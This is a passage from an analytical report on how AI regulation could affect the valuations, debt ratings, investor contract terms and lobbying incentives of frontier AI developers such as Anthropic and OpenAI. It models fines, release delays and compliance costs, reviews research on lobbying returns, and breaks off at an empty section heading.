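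The rating covered about $4.4 billion of junior debt in a $35 billion chip financing. This debt yields about 8.5%, while the senior debt, which the chip maker Broadcom guarantees, pays 5.75%. The difference costs the borrower about $121 million a year. It reflects any risk lenders see from government action, along with ordinary business risk and the chance that junior lenders recover less in a default.

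Regulation could still matter more to Anthropic's lenders than to Microsoft's because Anthropic has fixed computing commitments. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026), Anthropic has $70.7 billion in payments due in the year after September 2026, just over half of its cash and short-term investments. A long ban would therefore be a much greater risk to lenders than a brief suspension. Fund managers expected a BB rating in November, one step lower than KBRA's.

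### Why AI law seldom gets a number

Analysts may leave AI law out of their figures because they think its effect is small. They would be right about the American transparency laws, whose penalties are tiny compared with Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value.

Rules that can stop sales are harder to dismiss. If Anthropic faced a 10% chance of a rule that cut its value by 30%, the expected loss would be $45 billion. Analysts might still leave such rules out because they can't estimate them, and an invented probability would add another doubtful input to the valuation. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubts that anyone can forecast the AI industry even five years ahead, and argues that a valuation's inputs usually matter far more than its mathematics.

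But a licensing law is no harder to predict than other things analysts already forecast. Moody's gave a probability for artificial general intelligence by 2030, and Rolfes estimated Anthropic's revenue for that year. The forecasting company FutureSearch revised its estimates of Anthropic's value within days of the June order, so analysts can put a rough number on the risk. They more likely omit it because companies give them no figure to start from and their clients are arguing about growth.

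Conflicts of interest may also contribute. In June, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley were in early talks to underwrite Anthropic's listing, according to Rolfes, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley were leading OpenAI's. A bank that earns fees from selling shares has a reason to avoid research that makes those shares look less valuable. In 2003, ten firms, including those three, agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that their investment banking business had influenced their research. US rules now separate research from investment banking more strictly, but banks still have this incentive.

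Rating agencies face a similar problem because the companies they rate usually pay them. Moody's told its investors that it had rated more than $70 billion of debt in the last quarter of 2025 for companies including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that both companies' bankers have pressed for investment-grade ratings. Such a rating would let Anthropic borrow more cheaply from insurers and pension funds.

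Underwriting fees can't explain everything, however. New Constructs called Anthropic's listing the most ridiculous of the year and had good reason to look for weaknesses, yet it based its $144 billion figure on assumptions about growth and margins. The underwriters' analysts have probably not published yet, because by custom they wait 25 days after a US listing, which for Anthropic means mid-December.

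## How do private investors protect themselves against regulation?

Investors in a private company often can't sell their shares when a new rule worries them, so they negotiate protection before they pay. A contract can let them pay later, get their money back or be repaid before other shareholders. OpenAI's investors used such terms in 2024 and 2025 in case the company failed to restructure. The publicly known contract terms protect investors much less against AI safety law.

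### What the contract terms do

Most US venture investments start from model documents written by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade group, according to Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025). Lawyers for a multibillion-dollar round change much of the wording but work with the same basic terms.

| Term | What it gives investors | Who bears the loss if a rule changes |
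|---|---|---|
| Representation of legal compliance | A claim if the company was already breaking the law | Investors |
| Disclosure schedule | A list of known problems before they pay | Investors |
| Closing condition | A right not to pay until something happens | The company before payment, investors afterwards |
| Material-adverse-change clause | A right not to pay after a severe setback | The company before payment, but usually investors if the rule hits the whole industry |
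| Payment in stages | A right to keep later payments if the company misses a target | Investors for money already paid, the company for the rest |
| Liquidation preference | Repayment before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up | Ordinary shareholders first |
| Refund, or conversion into debt | A claim to the original money | The company and its other shareholders, if it can pay |
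| Information rights | Regular reports from the company | Investors |

A representation is a statement of fact by the company. In NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2024), the company states that it isn't breaking any law in a way that would have a "Material Adverse Effect", meaning serious harm to its business or finances. Investors can refuse to pay if the statement is false, or sue if they find out later. They have no claim if it was true when they paid, even if a legislature passes a new law the following month.

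According to the notes to the model agreement, venture investors mainly use representations to get information and don't expect to sue over honest mistakes. An investor who sued and won would also bear part of the damages through its own stake in the company, a tenth of them if it owned 10%.

The company lists any exceptions to its representations in a disclosure schedule. A developer that had received questions from the EU's AI Office could list them there, and investors who invested anyway couldn't later complain that it had hidden the inquiry. They would take on the risk, but they could ask for a lower price before investing.

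Closing conditions matter only if time passes between signing and payment, and most venture investors sign and pay on the same day. If there is a gap, the company usually has to confirm at payment that nothing has seriously harmed it since its last accounts. The NVCA model makes an exception for events affecting "the Company's industry generally". A law that required every frontier developer to get a licence would probably fall under that exception, while an export order against one developer might not. But the company also has to confirm that its financial results haven't seriously worsened, and the model makes no such exception there. Lawyers could therefore argue over whether the exception covers an industry-wide rule that had already reduced sales.

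Courts rarely let buyers out of a deal on these grounds. Delaware's Court of Chancery first did so in 2018, in a merger case involving the drug maker Akorn. Fixing Akorn's regulatory problems would have cost about a fifth of the company's value.

Paying in stages is more reliable. Suppose an investor promises $10 billion in two equal payments, and a rule halves the company's value after the first. The investor loses $2.5 billion if the contract lets it cancel the second payment, but would have lost $5 billion if it had paid everything upfront. Cancelling does, however, deprive the company of funding when it most needs it.

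Drug companies have long raised money in stages, with payments tied to regulatory approvals. The law firm Foley & Lardner sees the practice spreading to technology companies, particularly those with significant regulatory risk, and causing more disputes over whether a company has met its target. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) added standard wording for staged payments in October 2025. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the wording includes fallbacks such as a smaller payment, an extension or a period for renegotiation.

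A liquidation preference moves an investor's loss to other shareholders. Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for 10% of a company, at a post-money valuation of $100 billion. A new rule then reduces the company's value to $40 billion, and the owners sell it. Without a preference, the investor gets $4 billion. With a preference equal to the original investment, the investor gets $10 billion and the other owners share $30 billion instead of $36 billion. If the company does well, the investor converts the preferred shares into ordinary ones and keeps 10% of the gain.

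Information rights can help investors decide whether to invest in the next round, but they don't compensate investors for losses. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2025) notes in a guide for company lawyers that investors may also get a veto over certain company decisions.

### OpenAI's investors and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2024 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business, and investors' profits were capped. In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that investors putting in large sums needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (Fortune, 2024).

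In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Investors could withdraw their money if the company didn't become a for-profit, according to Computing's *OpenAI's record funding round comes with strings attached*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. PYMNTS reports in *Half of OpenAI's Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring* that OpenAI had promised to return the money if it didn't complete the change within two years. Another PYMNTS article describes a milder outcome, in which part of the investment that depended on the restructuring could turn into debt. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell exactly what investors would have received.

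A refund right is worth only as much as the company can pay. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, a little over half of what it had raised in that round. If the restructuring had failed, OpenAI would probably have had to raise money from new investors to repay the old ones, and the failure would have put many of them off.

SoftBank, a publicly traded Japanese group, made part of its next investment in OpenAI conditional on the company restructuring. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), it agreed on 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, of which it planned to pass $10 billion on to other investors. The deal valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank would pay $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December, but the December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the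 year, or in some circumstances by early 2026.

Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank's contribution would then have shrunk from $30 billion to $20 billion. The other investors' $10 billion would have stayed the same, according to NBC Philadelphia, so the whole round would have fallen from $40 billion to $30 billion. Some reports said that half the round depended on restructuring, probably because SoftBank's reduced commitment was $20 billion.

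OpenAI couldn't meet this condition on its own. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, examined what would happen to the nonprofit's charitable assets. Microsoft, a major investor, also had to agree. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued to stop the plan, and former employees and nonprofit leaders asked regulators to block it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025).

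OpenAI originally wanted to turn its nonprofit into a separate charity working in areas like health care and education, with no explicit role in AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that criticised the plan. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general, and let the nonprofit keep control of the company. Investors would still get conventional shares, and SoftBank's finance chief said nothing had really changed from SoftBank's point of view.

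OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after reaching agreements with both attorneys general. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors contributed $11 billion, which brought the round to $41 billion. SoftBank then owned about 11% of OpenAI.

SoftBank's protection turned out to be cheap. In December it paid the price set in March, although OpenAI's employees had sold shares at a $500 billion valuation in October. But the protection was incomplete, because SoftBank would still have had $20 billion invested in OpenAI if the restructuring had failed.

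The risk in this case came from charity and corporate law, not from AI safety law. The attorneys general obtained safety commitments from OpenAI, but they had the power to do that because a charity controlled the company, and they have no such power over Google or Meta. After OpenAI restructured, the special condition disappeared. SoftBank promised another $30 billion in February 2026, subject only to "customary closing conditions", according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

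Lawyers could write a condition about the restructuring fairly easily because it was a single event with a deadline, and everyone would know whether it had happened. New AI laws are harder to write a condition for because they could come from Congress, any of the 50 states or the EU, at any time and in many forms. An investor could still ask to withhold a payment if, say, Congress passed a licensing law before 2028. But a developer has much less influence over Congress than over its own restructuring, and would have little reason to accept that risk if other investors would pay without the condition.

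### Do any terms deal with AI law?

The NVCA purchase agreement has an optional clause on generative AI, but it mainly concerns companies that use AI tools. In it, the company states that it follows the tools' licence terms and the law, doesn't enter confidential information into tools that might train on it, and hasn't used AI in a way that endangers its ownership of its own products. A separate privacy clause covers laws on AI and automated decisions, but only where they concern personal data.

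The company's general statement that it obeys the law would cover California's SB 53. But the company has to disclose a violation only if it would cause serious harm, and SB 53's penalties are too small for that. The optional clause on export controls has no such threshold. In it, the company states that it has all the licences it needs and knows of no threatened investigation. Anthropic could probably have signed that clause truthfully the day before the government's order of June 2026.

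The NVCA's 2025 revisions mention AI because of US rules that, since 2 January 2025, have restricted American investment in certain Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies. The NVCA produced model wording dated 3 January and added it to the main purchase agreement that October. Companies now state that they don't do work the rules cover, and investors make similar statements about themselves. Foley & Lardner advise start-ups to spend two to four weeks checking their legal exposure before raising money, including whether they train AI on foreign cloud services.

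Lawyers acted quickly because these rules can make an investment itself illegal. SB 53 doesn't restrict who may buy a developer's shares, which may explain why frontier safety laws don't appear in NVCA's summary of changes to its *Model Legal Documents*.

Some contracts contain stronger wording. In a sample clause from Law Insider's *Common use of Generative AI Clause in Contracts*, a company states that the AI it has developed complies with all applicable laws and follows industry best practice, including on transparency, except for failures that wouldn't seriously harm the company. The clause would help an investor who discovered that a developer had hidden a major violation, but not one who invested before a new law banned the developer's next model.

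Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its prospectus, including agreements with its investors. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) highlights only commercial terms. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's stake is limited to 12%. The newsletter Augment Pulse also describes a staged investment by Amazon, with $5 billion upfront and up to $20 billion more if conditions are met.

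A revenue target can protect an investor against regulation without mentioning it. If a government took Anthropic's best model off the market and sales fell below the target, Google might be able to withhold money without proving that a rule caused the shortfall. Google also wouldn't need to have predicted which government would act. A revenue target may therefore protect an investor better than a clause about AI law, but it wouldn't help if a rule stopped Anthropic from releasing later models without affecting current sales.

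### Anthropic's $65 billion round

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, about 20 times its run-rate revenue, which had just passed $47 billion. Rolfes thought only very fast growth could justify that price. Large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon, and other investors supplied the remaining $50 billion.

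Anthropic disclosed no terms about regulation when it announced the round, about two weeks before the government's export order. Neither Anthropic nor the investors have said publicly that the investors had a right to their money back in such a case. They didn't need that right, because Anthropic went public in November at a much higher valuation.

Some of Anthropic's earlier investors were better protected because they held convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. If a government had ruined the business, Anthropic would have had to repay these investors before its shareholders got anything. Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion accounting loss at Anthropic to the notes, which became more valuable as the share price rose. Investors choose convertible notes for many reasons, and there is no evidence that these investors chose them because of AI law.

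US law may also have weakened some investors' rights. The round included Singapore's state-owned GIC and Temasek, and MGX of Abu Dhabi. Rights such as a board seat or access to confidential technical information can bring a foreign investment under national security review, according to definitions in NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025). A foreign fund that wants to avoid a review may therefore have to give up information that would help it foresee a regulatory problem.

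### What a headline valuation can hide

A post-money valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. It therefore values every share at the new shares' price, even if only the new shares carry protection.

Take the investor who paid $10 billion for 10% of a company. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a rule that would reduce the company's value from $100 billion to $40 billion and lead to a sale. With the liquidation preference, the investor's stake is worth $10 billion either way, so $10 billion is a fair price and the headline valuation is $100 billion. But the company's expected value is lower:

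0.75 × $100 billion + 0.25 × $40 billion = $85 billion

Suppose a protected investor pays $10 billion for 10% of a company, giving it a headline valuation of $100 billion, and a proposed rule has a 25% chance of passing. The other 90% of the shares are worth $75 billion, not $90 billion, because their owners would get $90 billion if the rule didn't pass but only $30 billion if it did. An investor without protection would pay only $8.5 billion for the same 10% stake, which would lower the headline valuation to $85 billion. Two equally risky companies can therefore have very different valuations, and the one with the higher valuation may just have given its investors better terms.

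In this example, the headline valuation is too high by the probability of the rule multiplied by the loss it would cause, which is the amount an unprotected investor would deduct for regulatory risk. The investors have shifted that risk to the other shareholders, so someone who looked only at the $100 billion would wrongly conclude that they weren't worried about regulation at all.

A preference can greatly distort the headline valuation even when the protected investors own little of the company. Anthropic's new investors bought about 6.7% of it. Suppose they had the same kind of preference and saw a 10% chance of a rule that would reduce Anthropic's value to $500 billion and lead to a sale. The preference would be worth about $3 billion to them. But the headline valuation applies their price to all the shares, so it would exceed the company's expected value by about $46.5 billion.

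The actual distortion at Anthropic was probably smaller. Preferred shares usually convert to ordinary shares when a company goes public, as SoftBank's were due to at OpenAI. Anthropic was already preparing to list, and a preference that would last only a few months wouldn't have been worth much. Other parts of the deal could also have raised the price. For example, the investors included the memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which could profit from selling to Anthropic as well as from its shares.

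Private companies rarely publish these contracts. Outsiders mostly learn about them when someone leaks the terms, when an investor such as SoftBank has to inform its own shareholders, or when the company goes public. The shortage of known clauses on AI law is therefore weak evidence that investors consider the risk small. They may have protected themselves in unpublished contracts, relied on broader terms such as revenue targets, or accepted the risk because so many others wanted to invest.

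## How much value could each kind of rule put at stake?

A rule that delayed all of Anthropic's future cash flows by three months would cost it about 19 times the EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models. Losing a large region would cost even more. These figures come from a simple model with invented probabilities, and are meant as an illustration, not a forecast.

### The model

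Value at stake is the probability that a rule takes effect, p, multiplied by the company's loss if it does, L:

value at stake = p × L

The company in the example has a valuation of $965 billion and run-rate revenue of $47 billion a year, the figures Anthropic announced in May 2026. L is the amount of the fine or, if the company loses a region, the value of all the cash flows that region would have produced.

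A delay takes one more step. If every cash flow arrives T years late, investors discount each one for an extra T years, so they divide the company's whole value, V, by (1 + r)^T. The loss is the difference between the old value and the new one:

L = V × (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

PitchBook's analyst assumed that Anthropic's shareholders require a return of 12% a year (r = 0.12). At that rate, a three-month delay (T = 0.25) lowers the company's value by 2.8%, or $27 billion.

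| What happens to the company | Loss | Share of value | Value at stake if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays a $1 million state penalty | $1 million | 0.0001% | $100,000 |
| It pays an EU fine of 3% of revenue | $1.41 billion | 0.15% | $141 million |
| It loses all revenue for 19 days | $2.4 billion | 0.25% | $240 million |
| All its future cash flows arrive three months late | $27 billion | 2.8% | $2.7 billion |
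| It loses a region that supplies a fifth of its cash flows | Up to $193 billion | 20% | Up to $19.3 billion |

Some of these loss estimates are probably too high. The EU bases its fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, which is far below the current run rate for a company growing this fast. The 19-day figure assumes the company sells nothing and saves no costs, but Anthropic kept selling its older models during its 19-day suspension in June. A company that lost access to a region could also sell some of the spare computing power to customers elsewhere.

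A 1% chance of losing the region puts $1.9 billion at stake, more than the maximum fine. A 5% chance of the three-month delay puts about as much at stake as that fine.

The May figures for Anthropic are out of date. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of its November listing, and with annual revenue of $68 billion (four times its third-quarter revenue), the fine would be $2 billion and the delay would cost $42 billion. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened 34% above the offer price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, the same delay would cost $56 billion. The delay would still cost at least 20 times as much as the fine.

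A bill in Congress would require developers to join a federal testing programme and ban them from deploying a covered model unless they complied, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The minimum fine for breaking either rule would be $1 million a day. That is less than 1% of the $129 million a day that the company in the example takes in, though Biometric Update considers it high enough to hurt even the largest companies. If the company could not deploy its best model, nearly all of its losses would come from the ban.

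### What compliance costs

Published estimates of compliance costs are tiny compared with the cost of a delay, even when critics of the rules made them.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, opposed New York's RAISE Act. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Even at $500 an hour, the highest first-year estimate would come to $1.4 million, or 0.003% of the example company's revenue.

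Every figure in the range is small for a company of this size, though Rinehart may be right that the wide range is a sign that nobody can predict what the law will cost. A stronger objection is that the figures are language models' guesses, which are no substitute for a developer's accounts. The guesses are also based on the June 2025 version of the bill, which included third-party audits and other duties, before New York amended it to resemble California's law more closely.

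The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, had a reason to show that they would be cheap. The analysis used a demanding draft from the European Parliament, not the final Act, and counted only work that developers weren't already doing. The largest costs were five extra staff to test each model for several months, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

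| Computing operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | About €1 million | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

A developer that uses a hundred times as much computing therefore pays less than twice as much to comply. Compliance costs are 19 times as large a share of investment for the smallest of these models as for the largest.

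The Future Society's estimate includes the evaluators' salaries but not any sales lost while they work. The Future Society assumes that the extra internal tests take three months for the smallest models and more than five for the largest. If the largest model's release had to wait for all of those tests, and the company's other cash flows were delayed with it, the delay formula would give a loss of about $47 billion, compared with €1.4 million in compliance costs. The length of the delay therefore matters far more than the evaluators' salaries, though a developer could avoid most of the delay by running the tests during training.

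Other estimates of the EU Act's cost are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17% on top of development costs. At 17%, compliance for the €2 billion model in the table would cost about €340 million, roughly 240 times The Future Society's figure. That is implausible for a frontier model, because most compliance work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips a developer uses. The percentage is more plausible for a small, inexpensive system.

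Official figures are of limited help. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that its package of changes to AI, cybersecurity and data rules could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The document doesn't separate out the savings from AI rules, and many thousands of companies would share the total. Even if a single developer received the full €5 billion, that would be less than a quarter of the cost of the three-month delay. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 covered costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, so it is little guide to what developers pay.

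AI may also make compliance cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI systems will be able to do much of the testing, reporting and legal monitoring that regulations require. But they can't shorten a waiting period set by law, such as the article's example of a rule that bars developers from distributing the weights of their most advanced models for six months. If AI does reduce the cost of paperwork, delays will make up an even larger share of the cost of regulation.

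### What changes the cost of a delay

The cost of a delay depends on its length and on the discount rate. The table keeps the company's value at $965 billion throughout.

| Delay | r = 8% | r = 12% | r = 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $6 billion | $9 billion | $12 billion |
| 3 months | $18 billion | $27 billion | $35 billion |
| 6 months | $36 billion | $53 billion | $69 billion |
| 1 year | $71 billion | $103 billion | $133 billion |

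For short delays, the share of value lost is roughly r × T, so doubling either nearly doubles the loss. Even the smallest figure in the table is four times the maximum EU fine.

The formula unrealistically postpones the company's costs along with its revenue. Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power whether or not it has a new model to sell. If a third of revenue eventually becomes free cash flow, roughly what PitchBook's analyst expected, the company's future revenue is worth about three times as much as the company. If all the revenue came three months late and none of the costs did, the loss would triple to about $81 billion. The true loss would probably be lower, since a company with fewer customers needs less computing power to serve them.

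On the other hand, the $27 billion is too high for a rule that delays one release without slowing the development of later models, because the old models usually stay on sale and keep bringing in revenue from existing customers. It is more realistic for a rule that slows everything the company does.

### Who else has to wait

The formula leaves out competition. If every developer has to wait three months, their existing models stay competitive for longer, which gives them more time to earn back what they spent on training. The loss could then be well below $27 billion.

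If only the example company has to wait, and it permanently loses 5% of its cash flows to competitors, that costs another $47 billion and brings the total to $74 billion. A permanent loss of just under 3% would double the cost of the delay.

Anthropic announced its own training delay on 30 November, when no competitor had agreed to wait. Under the formula, receiving all its cash flows six weeks late would reduce its value by 1.3%, before counting lost customers. Its shares instead opened about 7% higher, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

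One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly for shares that had been listed for less than two weeks. Unconfirmed rumours also circulated that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Some investors may have been relieved when Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay, while others may have bought the shares because they believed the rumours. Investors may also have decided that better security made a serious accident, or a harsh government response to one, less likely, a benefit that the delay formula omits.

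Amodei also wants a law that would make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before they use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. If a wait of that length delayed all future cash flows once, it would cost the example company between $18 billion and $27 billion. But the rule would apply to each big advance. If the company had to wait 90 days for each of four models in a row, all cash flows after the fourth wait would arrive almost a year late and lose more than 10% of their value.

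Those figures are probably too high, because a developer could presumably still sell each model during the wait, and its researchers could keep working with older ones. The rule would also bind Anthropic's American competitors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. By the same formula, that would cost it at most about $4 billion, unless it also lost customers.

### Rules that raise a company's value

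L can be negative, meaning the company gains from the rule, for example because the rule prevents an accident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers and governments can change how large the risks of AI are. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an accident that leads to a crackdown and cuts the example company's value by 40%. The expected loss is $19.3 billion. If a compulsory 30-day test halved the chance of the accident, the expected loss would fall by $9.7 billion, slightly more than the $9 billion cost of the delay.

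With a 2% chance of an accident, the same test would bring only $3.9 billion in benefit, and the company would be worse off. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. Two developers could therefore disagree about whether a testing law would raise or lower their value, even if they agreed on how long it would delay them.

A rule can also help a developer that would have taken the same precautions anyway. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, argues in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that developers that take safety steps lose ground to competitors that skip them, so minimum standards for everyone remove the penalty for being careful. If a developer tests its models for 30 days while its competitors don't, and permanently loses 2% of its cash flows as a result, it loses $19 billion on top of the cost of the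 delay. A law that made everyone test could save it most of that $19 billion. The RAISE Act would save it much less, because the final version mainly requires developers to publish and report information.

Companies may also gain if a rule burdens their smaller competitors. Suppose compliance costs every developer $10 million in the first year and 3% more each year after that. At a discount rate of 12%, those payments are worth $111 million today. If some small competitors left the market and their customers moved to the example company, raising its cash flows by 0.1%, the extra cash flows would be worth $965 million, almost nine times its compliance costs.

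Anthropic can't expect the state laws to drive small competitors out of business, because neither law is meant to cover small developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. A start-up with $50 million in revenue escapes the main duties. The largest developers could still gain a little on a competitor just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The concern about harm to smaller competitors is more reasonable for a rule without a revenue threshold, since a fixed cost falls much more heavily on smaller models, according to The Future Society's figures.

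### When lobbying pays

Lobbying can raise a company's value by making a costly rule less likely. If the example company lowered the probability of the three-month delay by one percentage point, it would gain:

0.01 × $27 billion = $270 million

Lobbying that lowered the probability by one percentage point would break even at a cost of $270 million. The gain is the same whether the probability falls from 10% to 9% or from 50% to 49%, although some probabilities are surely easier to shift than others. A $10 million campaign would pay for itself if it lowered the probability by only 0.04 percentage points, a change no outsider could detect.

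For other rules, one percentage point of probability is worth $10,000 in the case of a $1 million state penalty, $14 million for the maximum EU fine and $1.9 billion for the loss of the region. A company that looked only at its own cash flows would therefore spend almost nothing to avoid a state penalty and a great deal to keep officials from gaining the power to stop sales.

Research on the energy industry suggests that small changes in probability can make lobbying profitable. Karam Kang, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied all the energy bills in the US Congress of 2007–2008 and the industry's lobbying on them. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015), Kang estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy became law but earned an average return of more than 130%. Kang's summary, *Lobbying can have a small effect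 on policy enactment* (2015), gives the effect as 0.05 percent. If that means 0.05 percentage points, the same change in the probability of the three-month delay would be worth $13.5 million.

Another study, by the economist Ashwin Rode and a co-author, comes closer to measuring value at stake directly. It examined the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Congress considered the bill in 2009 and 2010 but never passed it. People bet on its chances in a prediction market, so the researchers could compare those odds with companies' share prices. If a company's shares fall by 0.5% relative to the market when a bill's odds rise by ten percentage points, investors apparently expect the bill to cost the company 5% of its value.

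The researchers then matched these estimates to what each company had spent on lobbying. The average return was more than 400%, and lobbying overall lowered the bill's chances by up to 12 percentage points, according to EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives 13 points. emLab also reports that companies expecting to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those expecting to gain, and that each extra dollar of lobbying had less effect than the one before.

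If AI developers together lowered the probability of a three-month delay by 13 percentage points, the example company would gain $3.5 billion. But it would gain that much even if the others paid for all the lobbying, so each developer has a reason to leave the lobbying to its competitors. A rule aimed at a single company doesn't create this problem, because nobody else would benefit from fighting it.

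The break-even calculation also leaves out lobbying that changes a bill's contents. Kang left this for future research, along with lobbying that keeps proposals off Congress's agenda. Suppose the three-month delay has a 10% chance of becoming law, and lobbyists persuade legislators to shorten it to 30 days without changing that chance. The company's value at stake falls from $2.7 billion to $0.9 billion. To gain as much from lobbying against the original bill, the company would have had to lower its chance of passing by almost seven percentage points.

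## Do companies with more at stake oppose regulation more?

AI companies have lobbied more as they have had more to lose from government decisions, but their positions on particular rules don't closely follow how much they have at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on frontier models more than the other large companies do, yet both signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. Anthropic also endorsed California's SB 53, which OpenAI and Meta lobbied against.

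### The claim and the data it needs

The idea that money drives opposition to AI rules combines three claims: a rule lowers a company's value, its managers know this, and companies with more to lose oppose the rule more. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

To test whether a rule lowers value, researchers need an estimated loss for each company. Share prices provide this estimate only for large shocks, such as the H20 restriction. Estimates for other rules come from models with invented probabilities.

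To show that managers know about the loss, researchers need evidence of what they believed at the time. Warnings in a 10-K are poor evidence, since lawyers write them to prevent lawsuits. Board papers and internal emails would be better, but outsiders usually see them only after a lawsuit or a leak. For example, a 2018 press report revealed the warnings that Google's lawyers had given executives about Google+.

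Testing the third claim requires knowing each company's position on the same rule and how hard it fought. Federal lobbying reports provide neither, because they don't have to state the company's side or how much it spent on a single bill. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) lists children's online safety, AI regulation and chip exports among the subjects Meta lobbied on in late 2025. Nvidia and Anthropic both lobby on export controls, but Nvidia wants looser ones and Anthropic has long called for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China.

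"More at stake" can also mean a larger loss in dollars or a larger loss as a share of the company's value, and the two measures rank the companies differently. Lobbying budgets should depend on the dollar loss, because saving $10 billion is worth the same to the owners of a small company as to Microsoft's. But if managers mainly fear for the company's survival, the share matters more.

### What happens in other industries

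The best evidence on exposure and lobbying covers US companies in general. Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019), in *Firm-Level Political Risk*, used transcripts of 178,173 earnings calls by 7,357 listed companies to measure the share of each call that was about political risk. They trained software on political and non-political texts to find two-word phrases typical of politics, counted how often those phrases appeared alongside words for risk or uncertainty, and divided by the length of the call. They did the same for each of eight topics, such as health care and economic policy.

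They then compared companies' risk on each topic with their lobbying reports. When a company's risk on a topic rose by one standard deviation, its probability of lobbying on that topic in the next quarter rose by 11% of the average. An average probability of 10%, for example, would rise to 11.1%. The link held when the researchers compared each company with itself over time on the same topic, so it doesn't just reflect some companies always lobbying more.

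This link may not be causal, since a company planning a lobbying campaign may also talk about the subject more. Hassan and colleagues don't claim that it is causal. They come closest to showing causation with three federal budget crises under President Obama, which arose because politicians failed to agree rather than because of trouble in the companies' own markets. A one-standard-deviation increase in the risk these crises created for a company raised its probability of lobbying on the budget by 2.4 percentage points, about 2.6 times the standard error.

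The study supports the claim that exposure leads to political activity, but that activity is not necessarily opposition. It measures exposure by counting talk of uncertainty, and the main results held after controlling for whether the political news was good or bad. A company facing unpredictable rules might lobby for a clear law. The increase in political activity was also concentrated among large companies, which keep more of the benefit when they change a policy.

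About 92% of the variation in political risk was specific to the company rather than shared across its industry or the whole economy, though some of this was measurement error. This should help anyone testing the claim on AI, because two developers can face quite different risks in the same quarter. Hassan and colleagues also cite Akey and Lewellen's finding that companies whose share prices respond most to policy uncertainty are more likely to donate to politicians.

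Research on AI lobbying is much less developed and mostly measures spending. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* accounts for lobbying only to rule it out as an explanation for share returns around the time of the EU's proposal, so it doesn't show who lobbied or why.

### What AI companies spend

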